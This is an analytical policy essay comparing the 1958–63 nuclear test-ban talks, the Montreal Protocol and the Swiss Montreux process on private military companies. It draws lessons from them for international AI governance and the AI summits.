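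The American estimates later proved much too pessimistic. In 1960 American experts related the magnitude *m* of an explosion to its force *Y* in kilotons by roughly

*m* = 3.9 + (2/3) log *Y*,

so a magnitude of 4.75 corresponded to 19 kilotons. Richards and Zavales give a later formula for the main Soviet test site,

*m* = 4.45 + 0.75 log *Y*,

which puts the same magnitude at only 2.5 kilotons. The threshold would therefore have restricted Soviet tests far more than the Americans realised. Romney had also estimated that 100 to 500 of the confusing earthquakes would occur in the Soviet Union and China each year. By the early 1970s seismologists knew that the number was close to zero.

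Nobody could have known this in 1960. The talks suffered a political setback that May, when the Soviets shot down an American U-2 spy plane and a summit in Paris collapsed. British Prime Minister Harold Macmillan blamed the failure to get a treaty that year on the American "'big hole' obsession" and the number of inspections it led the US to demand. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, and the conference ended the following January.

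### Eighteen nations in Geneva

The Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee first met in March 1962. It had five members from NATO, five from the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact and eight from neither: Brazil, Burma, Ethiopia, India, Mexico, Nigeria, Sweden and the United Arab Republic (Egypt). France boycotted it. The three nuclear powers kept negotiating privately in a subcommittee, while the other members studied the records of its meetings and raised questions in the plenary.

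On 16 April the eight presented a joint memorandum. It proposed building on existing national observation posts and having an international commission of scientists, possibly from non-aligned countries, assess the data. A government would have to help the commission explain any suspicious event and "could invite" it to visit the site. The memorandum did not make clear whether a government could decline to invite the commission. An earlier draft had stated the obligation more plainly, but the Indian delegate, Arthur Lall, insisted on vaguer wording. American officials thought this had spoiled the document, while Lall thought it had moved the document to an equal distance from both sides.

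The Americans and British asked whether inspections would be compulsory, but the eight refused to interpret their own memorandum. The Soviets later accused the West of ignoring the memorandum by demanding compulsory inspections. The memorandum named nobody who could settle this dispute, whereas at Camp David Begin and Sadat left their dispute over the Sinai settlers to the Israeli parliament.

The Western powers were willing to let non-aligned inspectors into the Soviet Union, but they wanted to use their own intelligence to choose which events to inspect, rather than leave that choice to non-aligned states. The US and Britain refused when Burma's delegate suggested that an international commission should choose. Officials from neutral countries were also not always impartial. In June 1963 Swedish police arrested Colonel Stig Wennerström, one of Sweden's disarmament specialists, for spying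 for the Soviet Union.

The eight had more influence on the scope of the treaty. Brazil argued that countries could already detect tests in the atmosphere and should ban them at once. By early August 1962 all eight supported a partial ban. Their support was one reason the US and Britain presented two draft treaties on 27 August, a comprehensive one with compulsory inspections and a partial one with no international controls. The Soviet Union rejected both, complaining that the partial treaty would legalise underground tests.

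### Pugwash and the number of inspections

Scientists from both sides also met unofficially. In 1955 Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein called for scientists to discuss the danger of nuclear war, and in July 1957 Russell and the physicist Joseph Rotblat brought 22 of them to the village of Pugwash in Nova Scotia. This was the first of a series of meetings known as Pugwash. The participants spoke for themselves, at least formally, but some also advised their governments, so ideas from Pugwash could reach official negotiators without anyone having to propose them in the talks first.

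Some Western officials regarded Pugwash as a channel for Soviet propaganda. Cyrus Eaton, the industrialist who paid for the first meeting, openly sympathised with Soviet positions and accepted the Lenin Peace Prize in 1960. Soviet scientists needed their government's permission to attend and could hardly contradict its positions, whereas Western scientists often criticised their own governments. A joint statement could therefore put more pressure on Washington than on Moscow, even if the organisers did not intend to favour either.

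At a Pugwash conference in London in September 1962, American and Soviet scientists proposed sealed, unmanned seismic stations, soon known as "black boxes". The stations would record tremors inside the Soviet Union without permanent foreign staff and make it harder for the host country to tamper with the data. Soviet diplomats took up the idea in the official talks that autumn. On 19 December Khrushchev wrote to President Kennedy offering three such stations and two or three inspections a year.

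Khrushchev believed the American negotiator Arthur Dean had told a Soviet official that two to four inspections would be enough. Dean said he had mentioned eight to ten. The US later came down to seven, but the Soviets would not go above three.

A hypothetical example shows what this difference was worth. In 1962 the US expected 50 to 75 unidentified tremors a year in the Soviet Union. Suppose that there are 60, that five of them are secret tests, and that the inspectors choose at random. The chance that three visits include at least one of the tests is

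1 − (55/60 × 54/59 × 53/58) = 0.23.

With seven visits the chance rises to 47 percent. Good intelligence would improve both figures, but inspectors might not find evidence even at the right place. Investigators needed more than two months to find radioactive material from Rainier, although they knew exactly where the explosion had occurred. Swedish scientists doubted that inspections would find much, and American scientists increasingly agreed.

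Seven inspections would have deterred cheating better than three, but neither would have provided anything close to certainty. A few months before Khrushchev's letter, the Mexican delegate, Luis Padilla Nervo, had told the committee that inspections were not the basic problem. He blamed domestic politics, prestige, suspicion and the hope of gaining a military advantage from more tests.

### Ten days in Moscow

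On 2 July 1963 Khrushchev announced that he would accept a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Averell Harriman for the United States and Lord Hailsham for Britain began talks in Moscow on 15 July, mostly with the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko. On 25 July they initialled a treaty that largely followed the Western partial draft the Soviets had rejected eleven months earlier. It required no inspections or international control posts.

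The small format alone cannot explain this success. The same three governments had negotiated without other countries from 1958 to January 1962, and again in the subcommittee in Geneva, and had failed both times. Dropping underground tests made agreement possible by removing the dispute over inspections, but the Soviet Union had rejected such a ban in August 1962, so its position also had to change. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened the US and Soviet governments, and Khrushchev's relations with China, which opposed a ban, were breaking down. The US and the Soviet Union had also just completed large series of atmospheric tests, so they had less to lose by stopping.

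Khrushchev had accepted the main terms before the talks opened, so the format probably explains how quickly the parties agreed more than why they agreed. Three delegations could finish the text in ten days without satisfying France or China, neither of which signed. The larger committee had already helped by making a partial ban respectable and giving the West a reason to draft one.

The partial ban was not perfectly verifiable either. In 1962 Paul Nitze, a US defence official, told a Senate subcommittee that the US had only "a very limited and unevaluated capability" to detect tests in outer space. Very small atmospheric tests inside the Soviet Union could also escape notice. The US accepted these risks, though it had refused to accept similar uncertainty about underground tests.

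The three original parties have complied with the treaty, although there were disputes over debris that escaped from underground explosions. It restricted them little, because they could continue testing underground. Richards and Zavales count more than 1,500 underground tests by six countries over the next three decades, about one a week. The treaty greatly reduced fallout, but it did not stop the US and the Soviet Union from developing new weapons.

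### When technical talks run ahead of political ones

The Conference of Experts shows the value and the danger of starting with technical talks. In seven weeks it produced enough agreement to bring three governments into formal negotiations. But the Americans treated its report as a scientific finding that new evidence could overturn, while the Soviets treated it as a settled bargain. When the evidence changed, an ordinary scientific correction therefore looked to the Soviets like a broken promise.

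Washington could have avoided part of this problem by deciding beforehand how much undetected testing it could accept. Fisk's idea of describing several networks would also have left the choice to political leaders, and the report could have explained how to revise its conclusions. But waiting for a political agreement before starting the technical work would have had a drawback too, because American research on detection expanded only after the experts' findings came into question. By the late 1960s, seismologists could monitor underground tests as well as the US had wanted in 1963, but the three powers had already settled for a partial ban. Governments did not agree on the text of a comprehensive treaty until 1996, and it is still not in force.

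Evaluators of AI models could make the same mistake, in talks between Washington and Beijing or in unofficial dialogues, by agreeing on a test for dangerous capabilities before their governments have decided what a developer must do if its model fails. If a better test later showed that more models were dangerous, the developers affected could claim, as Tsarapkin did, that the other side had changed the terms. AI tests will probably go out of date much faster than seismic estimates did, so the evaluators would need to agree at the start on who can revise the test and how often.

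## The Montreal Protocol: a convener committed to an outcome

In September 1987 governments meeting in Montreal agreed to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which damage the ozone layer. CFCs were cheap and non-toxic, and manufacturers used them in refrigerators, aerosol cans and insulating foam. The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) convened the talks. Its executive director, Mostafa Tolba, openly wanted CFC production to end, but governments still let him chair the most important meetings and write the central article of the treaty.

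The talks resembled those on frontier AI in several ways. A few chemical companies made most of the CFCs, and the United States, Japan and the European Community (EC, the forerunner of the European Union) accounted for about 90 percent of world production and consumption. That figure comes from briefing papers that the chief US negotiator, Richard Benedick, sent to his superiors (Benedick (1987), in *Domestic Policy Council Meeting on Protocol to Control Ozone-Depleting Chemicals*).

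The science was also in dispute. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorine from CFCs would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere and let more ultraviolet light reach the ground. The US National Academy of Sciences predicted an ozone loss of about 16 percent, then lowered its estimate to 2 to 4 percent in the early 1980s.

Nobody wanted to cut CFC production alone. The United States had banned most aerosol uses of CFCs in 1978, while European companies kept selling CFCs for spray cans. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) reports that American manufacturers lost an estimated 20 percent of the global market because of the ban.

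### Vienna and the workshops

The Vienna Convention of March 1985 committed governments to cooperate on ozone research but set no limits on CFCs. At the last moment, the United States and its allies introduced a resolution authorising UNEP to reopen negotiations and aim for a binding protocol in 1987. UNEP would first hold a workshop on the causes of ozone loss and the costs of possible controls. *Ozone Diplomacy* (2019) reports that the resolution passed despite opposition from European industry, with help from Denmark, West Germany and the Netherlands and pressure from Tolba. That spring, British scientists discovered the ozone hole over Antarctica, which nobody had predicted.

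After workshops in 1986, formal talks opened in Geneva that December with 25 governments, fewer than half as many as UNEP had expected. The EC and Japan wanted to postpone the next session from February to April, and the Soviet Union wanted to wait until after June. The delegates could not agree and left the date to Tolba (U.S. State Department, *Telegram From the Embassy in France to Multiple Recipients*, 1986), and the session took place in February.

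In April 1987 UNEP brought scientists to Würzburg in West Germany and had them run their different atmospheric models on the same nine scenarios. The results were very similar. UNEP's *Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group* (1987) records that Tolba told the next negotiating session that governments could no longer oppose controls by pointing to scientific disagreement. Japan complained that UNEP had not invited it to Würzburg, and representatives of the European CFC industry questioned the growth rates in the scenarios.

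The negotiators also planned to review the science in 1990 and every four years after that. Unlike the test-ban negotiators of 1958, they all knew beforehand that new findings could change the limits.

### A closed group and one draft

Tolba did not take part personally in the first two sessions. In February 1987 the US Deputy Secretary of State, John Whitehead, urged him to play an active role, and in April he came to Geneva. He told the plenary that he wanted a freeze in 1990 and then a cut of 20 percent every two years, reaching zero by 2000. He then met privately with the heads of a few delegations: the United States, Britain, Denmark, Belgium, the European Commission, Canada, Norway, the Soviet Union and Japan.

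The draft he wrote after these meetings was much weaker than his speech. It provided for a freeze, a 20 percent cut two years later and possibly a further 30 percent cut. He offered two options for deciding on the further cut: it would take effect only if a majority of the parties voted for it, or it would take effect unless two thirds voted against it. With 30 parties, supporters would need 16 votes under the first rule but only 11 under the second, because opponents would then have at most 19 of the 20 votes they needed to block the cut.

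No delegation formally accepted the draft. *Ozone Protection Negotiations* (Negroponte, 1987), a memorandum by the State Department official responsible, reports that Canada, the Nordic countries, Switzerland and New Zealand thought the draft might be too weak, while the EC, the Soviet Union and Japan thought it might be too strong. Tolba nevertheless told the plenary that states had agreed on the 20 percent cut, and called this a major breakthrough. The plenary took note of his text, attached it to its report and asked him to hold another round in Brussels.

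The Brussels meeting in June went less well. The EC's spokesman resisted compromise, which encouraged Japan and the Soviet Union to do the same. Belgium and Denmark, both part of the EC delegation, privately supported American proposals, which they could hardly have done in an open session. The EC, Japan and the Soviet Union did not endorse the 30 percent cut or any controls on halons, related chemicals used in fire extinguishers. Tolba put both into the next draft anyway, leaving the halon clause in square brackets, which mark unsettled text. According to a footnote in UNEP's *Seventh Revised Draft Protocol* (1987), he inserted every figure in the article on controls himself. Whitehead wrote to the White House that UNEP would present the text as "broad informal consensus", although any government could still change it in Montreal (U.S. State Department (1987)).

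Like Carter at Camp David, Tolba controlled the draft, but he needed a much larger meeting, the plenary, to adopt it. The plenary also gave his closed group its authority and some of its best arguments. For example, a scientific subgroup chaired by a Soviet official recommended regulating all the long-lived CFCs together, and Tolba cited that recommendation to delegations that wanted to leave two of them out. The closed group was still necessary because two full sessions of the plenary had failed to settle the size of the cuts.

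The wider meeting also improved the terms for countries that were not part of the small one. Tolba's July draft would have let countries that used less than 0.1 or 0.2 kilograms of the chemicals per person delay their cuts by five or ten years. In Montreal, where 55 countries took part, developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person got a ten-year delay. The conference kept Tolba's cuts of 20 and 50 percent, and 24 countries and the EC signed immediately.

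### What the treaty required

The parties would freeze their use of five CFCs at 1986 levels, cut it by 20 percent by 1994 and reach 50 percent by 1999. They would also freeze halons. To compare one CFC with another, the negotiators multiplied the quantity of each by its power to destroy ozone relative to CFC-11 and added the results. On the April session's estimates for 1985, world production of the three main CFCs, in millions of kilograms, came to

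340 × 1.0 + 440 × 1.0 + 160 × 0.8 = 908.

A 20 percent cut therefore meant removing about 182 million weighted kilograms, and each country could start with whichever CFC was cheapest to replace. Negotiators of AI agreements have no comparable unit for adding up the capabilities of different models.

Two further provisions dealt with countries' fear of cutting alone. The protocol would take effect only after ratification by eleven countries that together accounted for two thirds of global consumption, so no country had to start before most of the market was committed. Tolba's draft had set this threshold at 60 percent, and the United States wanted more than 80. A higher threshold gives better protection against competitors who stay out, but also makes it easier for them to block the treaty. An 80 percent threshold would have let countries with just over a fifth of consumption block it by refusing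 to ratify, while the two-thirds threshold raised that share to more than a third.

The other provision restricted trade. Parties would stop importing the controlled chemicals, and products containing them, from countries outside the treaty, and would stop financing CFC production there. *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), a U.S. State Department cable to American embassies, reports that Tunisia said in Montreal it planned a plant to supply its region. If Tunisia stayed out, the plant would lose customers as more of its neighbours joined. The restrictions made staying out more expensive without requiring UNEP to punish anyone.

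### DuPont and its European rivals

The American company DuPont had more than half of US capacity for making CFCs and nearly a quarter of world capacity. For years it argued that governments should wait for better science. In the summer of 1986 two of its own scientists found that continued growth in production would significantly reduce ozone under almost every scenario they tested. On 16 September an American association of CFC producers and users, which DuPont had helped organise, accepted the idea of a global limit on the growth of production capacity. That month DuPont also announced its support for an international protocol to limit CFC emissions, though it still saw "no immediate hazard" from current levels. It said that alternatives could reach the market in about five years if companies had an incentive to make them.

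DuPont also had a commercial reason to change its mind. It earned little from the older CFCs, partly because the aerosol ban had left American producers with too much capacity. Maxwell and Briscoe report that the substitutes were expected to sell for five to ten times as much. They would also be harder to make, which favoured companies with strong research departments. Customers would not pay the higher price while cheap CFCs remained on sale, so DuPont needed governments to create the market. Maxwell and Briscoe call an alliance like this between companies and environmentalists a coalition of "the green and the greedy".

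European producers, including Britain's ICI and France's Atochem, suspected that DuPont had secretly made a breakthrough in substitutes. They reluctantly accepted a global limit, but only one that left room for some growth. In Geneva the European Commission proposed a freeze and a 20 percent cut, and said going further would be pointless if major producers then refused to sign.

Companies had no vote, but their representatives attended some of the negotiating sessions. Five American industry representatives came in December, and federations of European chemical and aerosol companies came in April, along with environmental groups. Industry also supplied much of the data on global CFC production. Tolba's closed group consisted only of heads of delegation, so companies had to influence it through their governments. DuPont and ICI played an important part in shaping governments' positions, according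 to *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner, 2005).

Frontier developers lack DuPont's commercial incentive to support limits. A company that slows development of its most capable models has no substitute to sell at a higher profit, unless customers will pay extra for certified safety.

### How governments dealt with Tolba's preference

Delegates at the April session complained more about terms and procedure than about Tolba himself. One argued that UNEP's governing council had authorised talks only on CFCs, and Tolba agreed to ask it for permission to cover halons. Colombia approved the session's report only with reservations, because the working papers had not been translated into Spanish. Ghana pointed out how few experts from developing countries were taking part, and Venezuela said the meeting had not treated those countries' situation in enough depth. Tolba promised to improve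 translation and attendance. Many delegates thanked him for leading the informal talks.

The EC had grounds for a more serious complaint, that Tolba's wish for strong controls helped the American side in practice, whatever he thought of the United States. The US government had asked him to step in, congratulated him afterwards and found his July draft close to its own position.

The EC, Japan and the Soviet Union probably put up with this because Tolba could not bind them. They could change his draft in Montreal or refuse to sign the treaty. He had also shown he would settle for much less than he wanted, since his April draft stopped at a 50 percent cut, though he had just called for cutting to zero. Being believed mattered less for him than for the mediators Kydd describes, because delegations stated their positions to one another and the scientific case rested on models other people had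 built.

### London and the fund

Developing countries had more lasting objections. India sent only a silent observer to Montreal, and China took part but did not sign there. Both had large populations that were only beginning to buy refrigerators, and the treaty would eventually require them to replace a cheap chemical with expensive ones developed by Western companies.

Two weeks after the Montreal conference, scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica had fallen about 15 percent below the previous record low. In March 1988 DuPont said that cuts of 50 percent were not enough and called for a total phase-out, as the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers* reported.

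In June 1990 the parties met in London for the first major revision of the treaty. The government delegates again did much of the work in closed sessions, this time with manufacturers and environmental groups present (Los Angeles Times (1990)). India's environment minister, Maneka Gandhi, clashed with the United States and other industrialised countries over how poorer countries would obtain the new technology. The industrialised countries agreed to a fund of up to $240 million over three years to help developing countries with the cost of switching, with the United States paying a quarter. Gandhi then said she would urge her government to join the treaty, a day after China made a similar announcement (Los Angeles Times, *53 Nations Pledge to Ban Ozone Destroyers by 2000* (1990)).

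The fund directly addressed the complaint about cost, which adding seats to Tolba's closed group might not have done. In London, the parties also agreed that industrialised countries would end CFC production by 2000, the date Tolba had proposed in 1987. Every member of the United Nations has since ratified the protocol.

### Substitutes, American pressure or Tolba

Maxwell and Briscoe consider DuPont's decision to support international regulation the critical moment in the controversy. The decision made a treaty easier, but it does not explain the size of the cuts. DuPont and its allies had asked for limits on emissions or growth, and DuPont preferred a transition of 20 to 30 years. Substitutes were not ready in 1987. American officials believed that industry could make the first 20 percent reduction with existing products but would need new ones for the next 30 percent. Substitutes therefore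 cannot fully explain the treaty, because the treaty was partly a cause of their development.

American pressure is a stronger explanation. From the start the US sought a freeze followed by steep reductions, and its ambassadors lobbied foreign governments to support this. A court order required the US Environmental Protection Agency to decide on further domestic controls by November 1987. The Senate voted 80 to 2 for an agreement that would cut the chemicals by at least half, and bills in Congress would have imposed cuts of up to 95 percent on American companies alone, so those companies had good reason to want a treaty that also bound their foreign competitors.

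But the US government was itself divided in the spring of 1987. The Interior Department and the White House science office opposed any cut beyond 20 percent. By then the argument in Washington was about whether to support Tolba's draft, and Negroponte warned that departing from it significantly would cause political damage. President Reagan sided with those who wanted a strong treaty. The National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024) gives much of the credit to a White House analysis which found that inaction would cost far more than a ban. Tolba's draft probably helped too, by giving American officials an international text to defend against their own colleagues.

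The talks moved faster after Tolba joined them in April, but that is weak evidence of his influence. The EC had changed its position since February, and it credited the change to an earlier draft by the Austrian chairman, Winfried Lang. The Würzburg results had also just arrived. A freeze and a 20 percent cut would probably have been possible without Tolba, because the EC had already proposed both. The United States did more than Tolba to bring about the additional 30 percent cut, but he kept it in the text after the EC, Japan and the Soviet Union had declined to endorse it, so they had to argue in Montreal to remove it.

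## The Montreux process: Switzerland convenes states and private military companies

Switzerland gave private military and security companies a more direct role than chemical manufacturers had in Montreal, where the manufacturers had to influence the treaty through their governments. The security companies helped write a code for their own conduct and hold a third of the seats on the board that oversees it. But Switzerland turned to them only after governments had agreed on what existing law required of states.

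Private military companies guard convoys and buildings, maintain weapons, train soldiers and sometimes detain prisoners. The United States relied on them heavily in Iraq and Afghanistan, and by 2009 some had well over 10,000 staff. When their guards harmed civilians, it was often unclear who had to act. If an American agency hired a British company to protect its staff in Iraq and the guards shot a bystander, three governments could be involved. Peter Maurer, a Swiss ambassador, described the usual "blame game" at a panel recorded in the International Peace Institute's *Beyond Market Forces* (2009). One government would point out that another had hired the company, the second would hold the company responsible, and a third would claim that it could do nothing.

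### Governments restate the law

In December 2005 the Swiss cabinet instructed its foreign ministry to launch an international initiative on private military companies, according to the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs. The ministry worked with the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva-based humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war. Government experts met five times between January 2006 and September 2008. Maurer said the Swiss had invited a selected group of countries because a few countries hired most of the companies and a few others had them on their territory.

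Seventeen states endorsed the Montreux Document on 17 September 2008. They included the United States, Britain and China, as well as Iraq, Afghanistan and Sierra Leone. Slater reported for Swissinfo that 18 countries took part in the meetings, and Maurer acknowledged "one or two withdrawals or skepticism" at the end.

An earlier Swiss and ICRC draft would have been binding. According to Prem (2021), in *The regulation of private military and security companies*, it was dropped because several governments, including those of the United States, Britain and Canada, would not accept a binding treaty. Companies and civil society groups were consulted until the last round but had no vote. Prem reports that governments excluded everyone else from that round, partly to avoid human rights groups that wanted firmer obligations.

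The final text, reprinted in the ICRC's *The Montreux Document* (2009), contains 27 statements of existing law and 73 good practices. According to its preface, it creates no new legal obligations. The text sets out each state's duties according to its relationship with a company. In the example above, the United States is the contracting state, Britain the home state and Iraq the territorial state. All three must, within their power, ensure that the company respects the laws of war, and they must have criminal laws against grave breaches of the Geneva Conventions. The United States also may not put the company in charge of a prisoner-of-war camp, because the Conventions reserve that job for a state officer.

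The promise to add no new legal obligations made it easier for the United States to attend, since it wanted to stay free to use contractors. As a result, the document placed no new limits on anyone. It still had some value, because governments that had endorsed a list of their duties could no longer easily claim that no law applied to contractors.

### The companies accept duties

Companies cannot formally join the Montreux Document. The industry therefore asked Switzerland for a mechanism that would hold companies directly accountable, according to ICT4Peace's *Defining State Responsibility for PMSCs* (2024). Work on a code began in January 2009, and the main trade associations committed to it that June. Companies then wrote a draft with the Swiss foreign ministry and two Geneva institutes (*Fact Sheet ICoC*, 2011). Governments, companies and civil society groups revised it in a series of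 workshops and agreed on the final version in September 2010.

The code's 70 provisions restrict the use of force and detention, prohibit torture and gender-based violence, and set standards for how companies manage their staff. Fifty-eight companies signed it on 9 November 2010. Human Rights First's *58 Firms Sign Historic International Code of Conduct* (2010) called it a strong document whose value would depend on enforcement.

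Because the governments had gone first, the drafters of the code could build on an agreed account of the law. Maurer insisted that voluntary codes were "no substitute for state action", and governments could less easily pass their own duties to the companies because those duties were already in writing by 2010.

The oversight body, the International Code of Conduct Association (ICoCA), came last, and Switzerland hosted its launch in September 2013. ICoCA certifies companies, monitors them and handles complaints. Its board has twelve members, four each from governments, companies and civil society. Prem reports that a decision needs two thirds of the board, including at least two votes from each group. Any three members of one group can therefore block a decision, even if the rest of the board supports it. This protects each group from the other two, but it also lets the companies veto decisions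 by the body that supervises them.

### Why companies joined

Many companies disliked the alternative to the code, a binding convention that a United Nations working group of independent experts was drafting. The convention would have stopped governments from outsourcing combat, intelligence work and interrogation. The group also kept using the word "mercenary". An industry representative told Prem that the advantage of the code was that "we, industry, have a seat at the table".

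Signing could also bring in business. At the ceremony in 2010, Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, told companies that a commitment to high standards would make them more attractive to clients. In 2013 the department expected to require membership in the association from bidders for its next Worldwide Protective Services contract, under which companies guard American diplomats, as long as the association attracted significant industry participation (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *State Department to Incorporate International Code of Conduct*). Each company that joined made this requirement more likely, and companies that stayed out would be unable to bid once it took effect.

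The Pentagon also supported the code after Congress told it to develop a standard for its security contractors. Pentagon officials had noticed that American government contracts accounted for only a small part of the private security in Iraq, so they wanted a standard that would also cover guards working for other clients.

Switzerland could not have offered these rewards itself. In terms of the earlier formula for incident notices, American purchasing raised *L*, the amount a company loses if others discover a breach, but did much less to raise *p*, the chance of discovery. The State Department does, however, supervise its own guards closely. According to a case study by ICoCA, its agents check the guards' 164 hours of training.

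### Members, complaints and penalties

The number of companies rose quickly while they could sign without passing any test, then fell sharply when the association introduced one. The table combines figures from Human Rights First, Prem and the association's annual report, ICoCA (2025).

| Date | Companies | What they had done |
|---|---|---|
| November 2010 | 58 | Signed the code |
| February 2013 | 708 | Signed the code |
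| About 2017 | 95 | Joined as transitional members, with two years to obtain certification |
| October 2025 | 177 | 85 certified, 22 transitional, 70 affiliates |

By 2017, the total had fallen by 87 percent. Most of the early signatories were apparently willing to sign the code but not to be audited. Membership has grown by almost 18 percent a year since 2022, and ICoCA reports that most of the larger security companies in Iraq are now members.

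Enforcement is harder to judge. In 2025 ICoCA received nine complaints against security companies and had seven active compliance concerns. It expelled no members, and its summary gives no figure for suspensions. Nine complaints is very few for companies working in 106 countries and territories, which could mean either that the guards behave well or that their victims have never heard of ICoCA. The association says that most victims of abuses by private security providers get no justice. It has promised to publish more about its monitoring and complaints.

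In December 2024 ICoCA staff visited the North Mara gold mine in Tanzania, where UN experts had alleged human rights violations. They interviewed guards, managers, police and local people, and found no credible evidence against the certified company that guarded the mine. They did not investigate the public police. ICoCA gave its detailed report to the company and the mine's owner, Barrick, so outsiders have only the summary. ICoCA's budget in 2024 was about 2 million Swiss francs, and part of its income comes from the companies it monitors.

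Governments have been more willing to endorse the Montreux Document than to join ICoCA. According to the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *The Montreux Document*, 61 states and three international organisations now support the document. Only eight governments belong to ICoCA: Australia, Canada, Norway, Sweden, Switzerland, Britain, the United States and Uruguay. China and Iraq, which both endorsed the document in 2008, are not members, although more ICoCA member companies operate in Iraq than anywhere else. Russia, the home of the Wagner Group, neither helped write the document nor joined ICoCA.

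In *The Montreux Document is more relevant today*, published by the Federal Department of Foreign Affairs, Swiss officials said that 46 of the participating states have a specific law on these companies. They also cited a study that linked national implementation to less violence against civilians, though governments that pass such laws may have been more careful to begin with. In 2010 Aegis, a British company that worked for the US Defense Department in Iraq and Afghanistan, set up an office in Switzerland, which still had no federal rules for such companies. The resulting embarrassment and debate helped produce a Swiss law, in force since 2015, that requires companies to declare planned security work abroad to the government before they begin.

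### Did voluntary rules shield the industry?

Prem argues that the United States and Britain used the Swiss process to get around the United Nations, where critics of private force had more votes. In 2010 the Human Rights Council voted 32 to 12, with 3 abstentions and no Western support, to set up an intergovernmental group to consider a binding convention. The American delegate said that a new treaty would divert attention from the Montreux Document and the code. By 2017 the group had frozen its discussion of whether to recommend a binding instrument. Prem adds that certification makes companies look responsible whatever their guards do in the field.

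The dates support only part of this argument. Switzerland began its initiative in 2005, but the UN experts did not circulate their draft convention until July 2009, ten months after Montreux. The United States and Britain could hardly have joined the Swiss talks to escape that draft, though they had good reason to expect something like it. They did later use the results of the talks against the treaty.

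Prem's stronger criticism is about the code's scope. Companies pressed the drafters to remove the word "military", so the code covers security services but contains little on training armies or maintaining weapons. The drafters also had to accept that the industry would continue to exist. Campaigners such as War on Want, which wants to end the privatisation of security, stayed out of the process, and participants dismissed them as unrealistic.

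Maurer called the Montreux Document a way of limiting harm that did not address the causes of the problem. Shaista Shameem, who chaired the UN experts, agreed in 2009 that self-regulation was a significant step but thought it insufficient without binding rules. The practical reply to the critics is that a convention without the United States and Britain would have left out the industry's main customers and the home states of some of its largest companies. A 1989 convention against mercenaries had little effect for the same reason. Some companies seem to have found the code too demanding. The preface to Saner (2015) describes separate industry guidelines, designed to deter stricter regulation, that worked against both the code and the Montreux Document.

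Nobody can know whether pressure for a treaty would have grown if the Swiss had offered no alternative. When the UN Human Rights Council's group later resumed its work, governments were still divided over a binding instrument, and the European Union again cited the Montreux Document as evidence that the companies were not unregulated.

### Swiss neutrality and its competitors

Switzerland's good offices include acting as a "protecting power", representing a state in a country with which that state has no diplomatic relations, as it does for the United States in Iran. Swissinfo's *More than a messenger* reports that Switzerland once held more than 200 such mandates for 35 states and now has eight.

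Switzerland did much more than provide good offices in the Montreux process. It chose the participants, framed the subject as one of humanitarian law and drafted text with the ICRC. It was neutral between the governments, but it wanted contractors to obey the laws of war. Neither Washington nor Beijing had much reason to fear that the Swiss were helping the other. Campaigners who wanted to abolish the industry, however, thought Switzerland had already sided with the companies by accepting that the industry would continue to exist.

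Switzerland's long involvement also mattered more than its neutrality. Since 2014 Switzerland and the ICRC have chaired a forum where governments discuss how to apply the Montreux Document. A Swiss official chairs ICoCA's board, and the Swiss government pays part of ICoCA's costs. Few mediators in the earlier cases stayed involved for so long after an agreement was signed.

Qatar, Oman, Norway and Austria are now strong competitors to Switzerland in mediating talks between hostile governments, and some may have better contacts with the parties. When US Vice President JD Vance met Iranian representatives at the Bürgenstock resort in 2026, Switzerland provided the security, but Qatar owned the hotel and paid for the accommodation. Neutrality also does not guarantee attendance. In 2024, the UN General Assembly asked Switzerland to organise a conference on the Geneva Convention that protects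 civilians, with the Israeli-Palestinian conflict in mind. Switzerland cancelled it because too few states would come and several objected to the planned declaration.

Switzerland could follow the Montreux sequence for AI, perhaps around the summit it is due to host in Geneva in 2027. Breaking into other people's computers is already a crime in most countries, so governments could first agree on what existing law requires when a developer's AI agents do this abroad. Developers could then write a rule on incident notices. No comparable body of law governs how fast a company may develop its models, so talks on pacing would have to create new obligations from the start, which the United States refused to do at Montreux.

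Government purchasing could also strengthen voluntary promises such as those American developers made in Washington in September 2026. But an American contract gives a Chinese developer no reason to comply, so Beijing would have to set a similar condition for its own suppliers.

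## The AI summits and the UN dialogue: large meetings with a host government

Britain, South Korea, France and India hosted the first four international AI summits, and Switzerland will host the fifth in Geneva in 2027. The host decides whom to invite and what to discuss, and no permanent secretariat carries the work from one summit to the next. In July 2026 the United Nations held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which was open to all its members.

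| Meeting | Who took part | Text | Who stayed out | Host's emphasis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries including China, the EU, selected companies and researchers | Declaration on the risks of frontier AI | No government | Safety |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Leaders of ten countries and the EU by video, a wider group of ministers, companies | Leaders' declaration, ministers' statement, company commitments | China attended the ministers' session but did not sign | Safety, innovation and inclusion |
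| Paris, February 2025 | About 100 countries, companies, campaigners | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, with about 60 signatories | United States and Britain | Public benefit and French industry |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | About 100 countries, companies, campaigners | Declaration endorsed by more than 80 countries | No major AI power | Development and wider access |
| UN dialogue, Geneva, July 2026 | 163 national delegations, over 1,000 other organisations | Summary by the two chairs | There was nothing to sign | Participation by all countries |

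### From Bletchley to Seoul

Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, wanted to draw attention to the rapid development of AI and its safety risks, according to BAKOM (2026), the Swiss communications office. He invited China to the summit despite objections from his own party. Every government present signed the Bletchley Declaration, which recognised that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" but set no limits on anyone.

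The full meeting agreed that a danger existed, but on the second day Sunak took the question of what companies should do about it to a smaller group of friendly governments and developers, without China. This group agreed that governments should take part in testing new models before release. Bletchley also led to an international scientific report on AI safety, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and Britain and the United States announced government institutes to test models. The report and the institutes have probably mattered more than the declaration.

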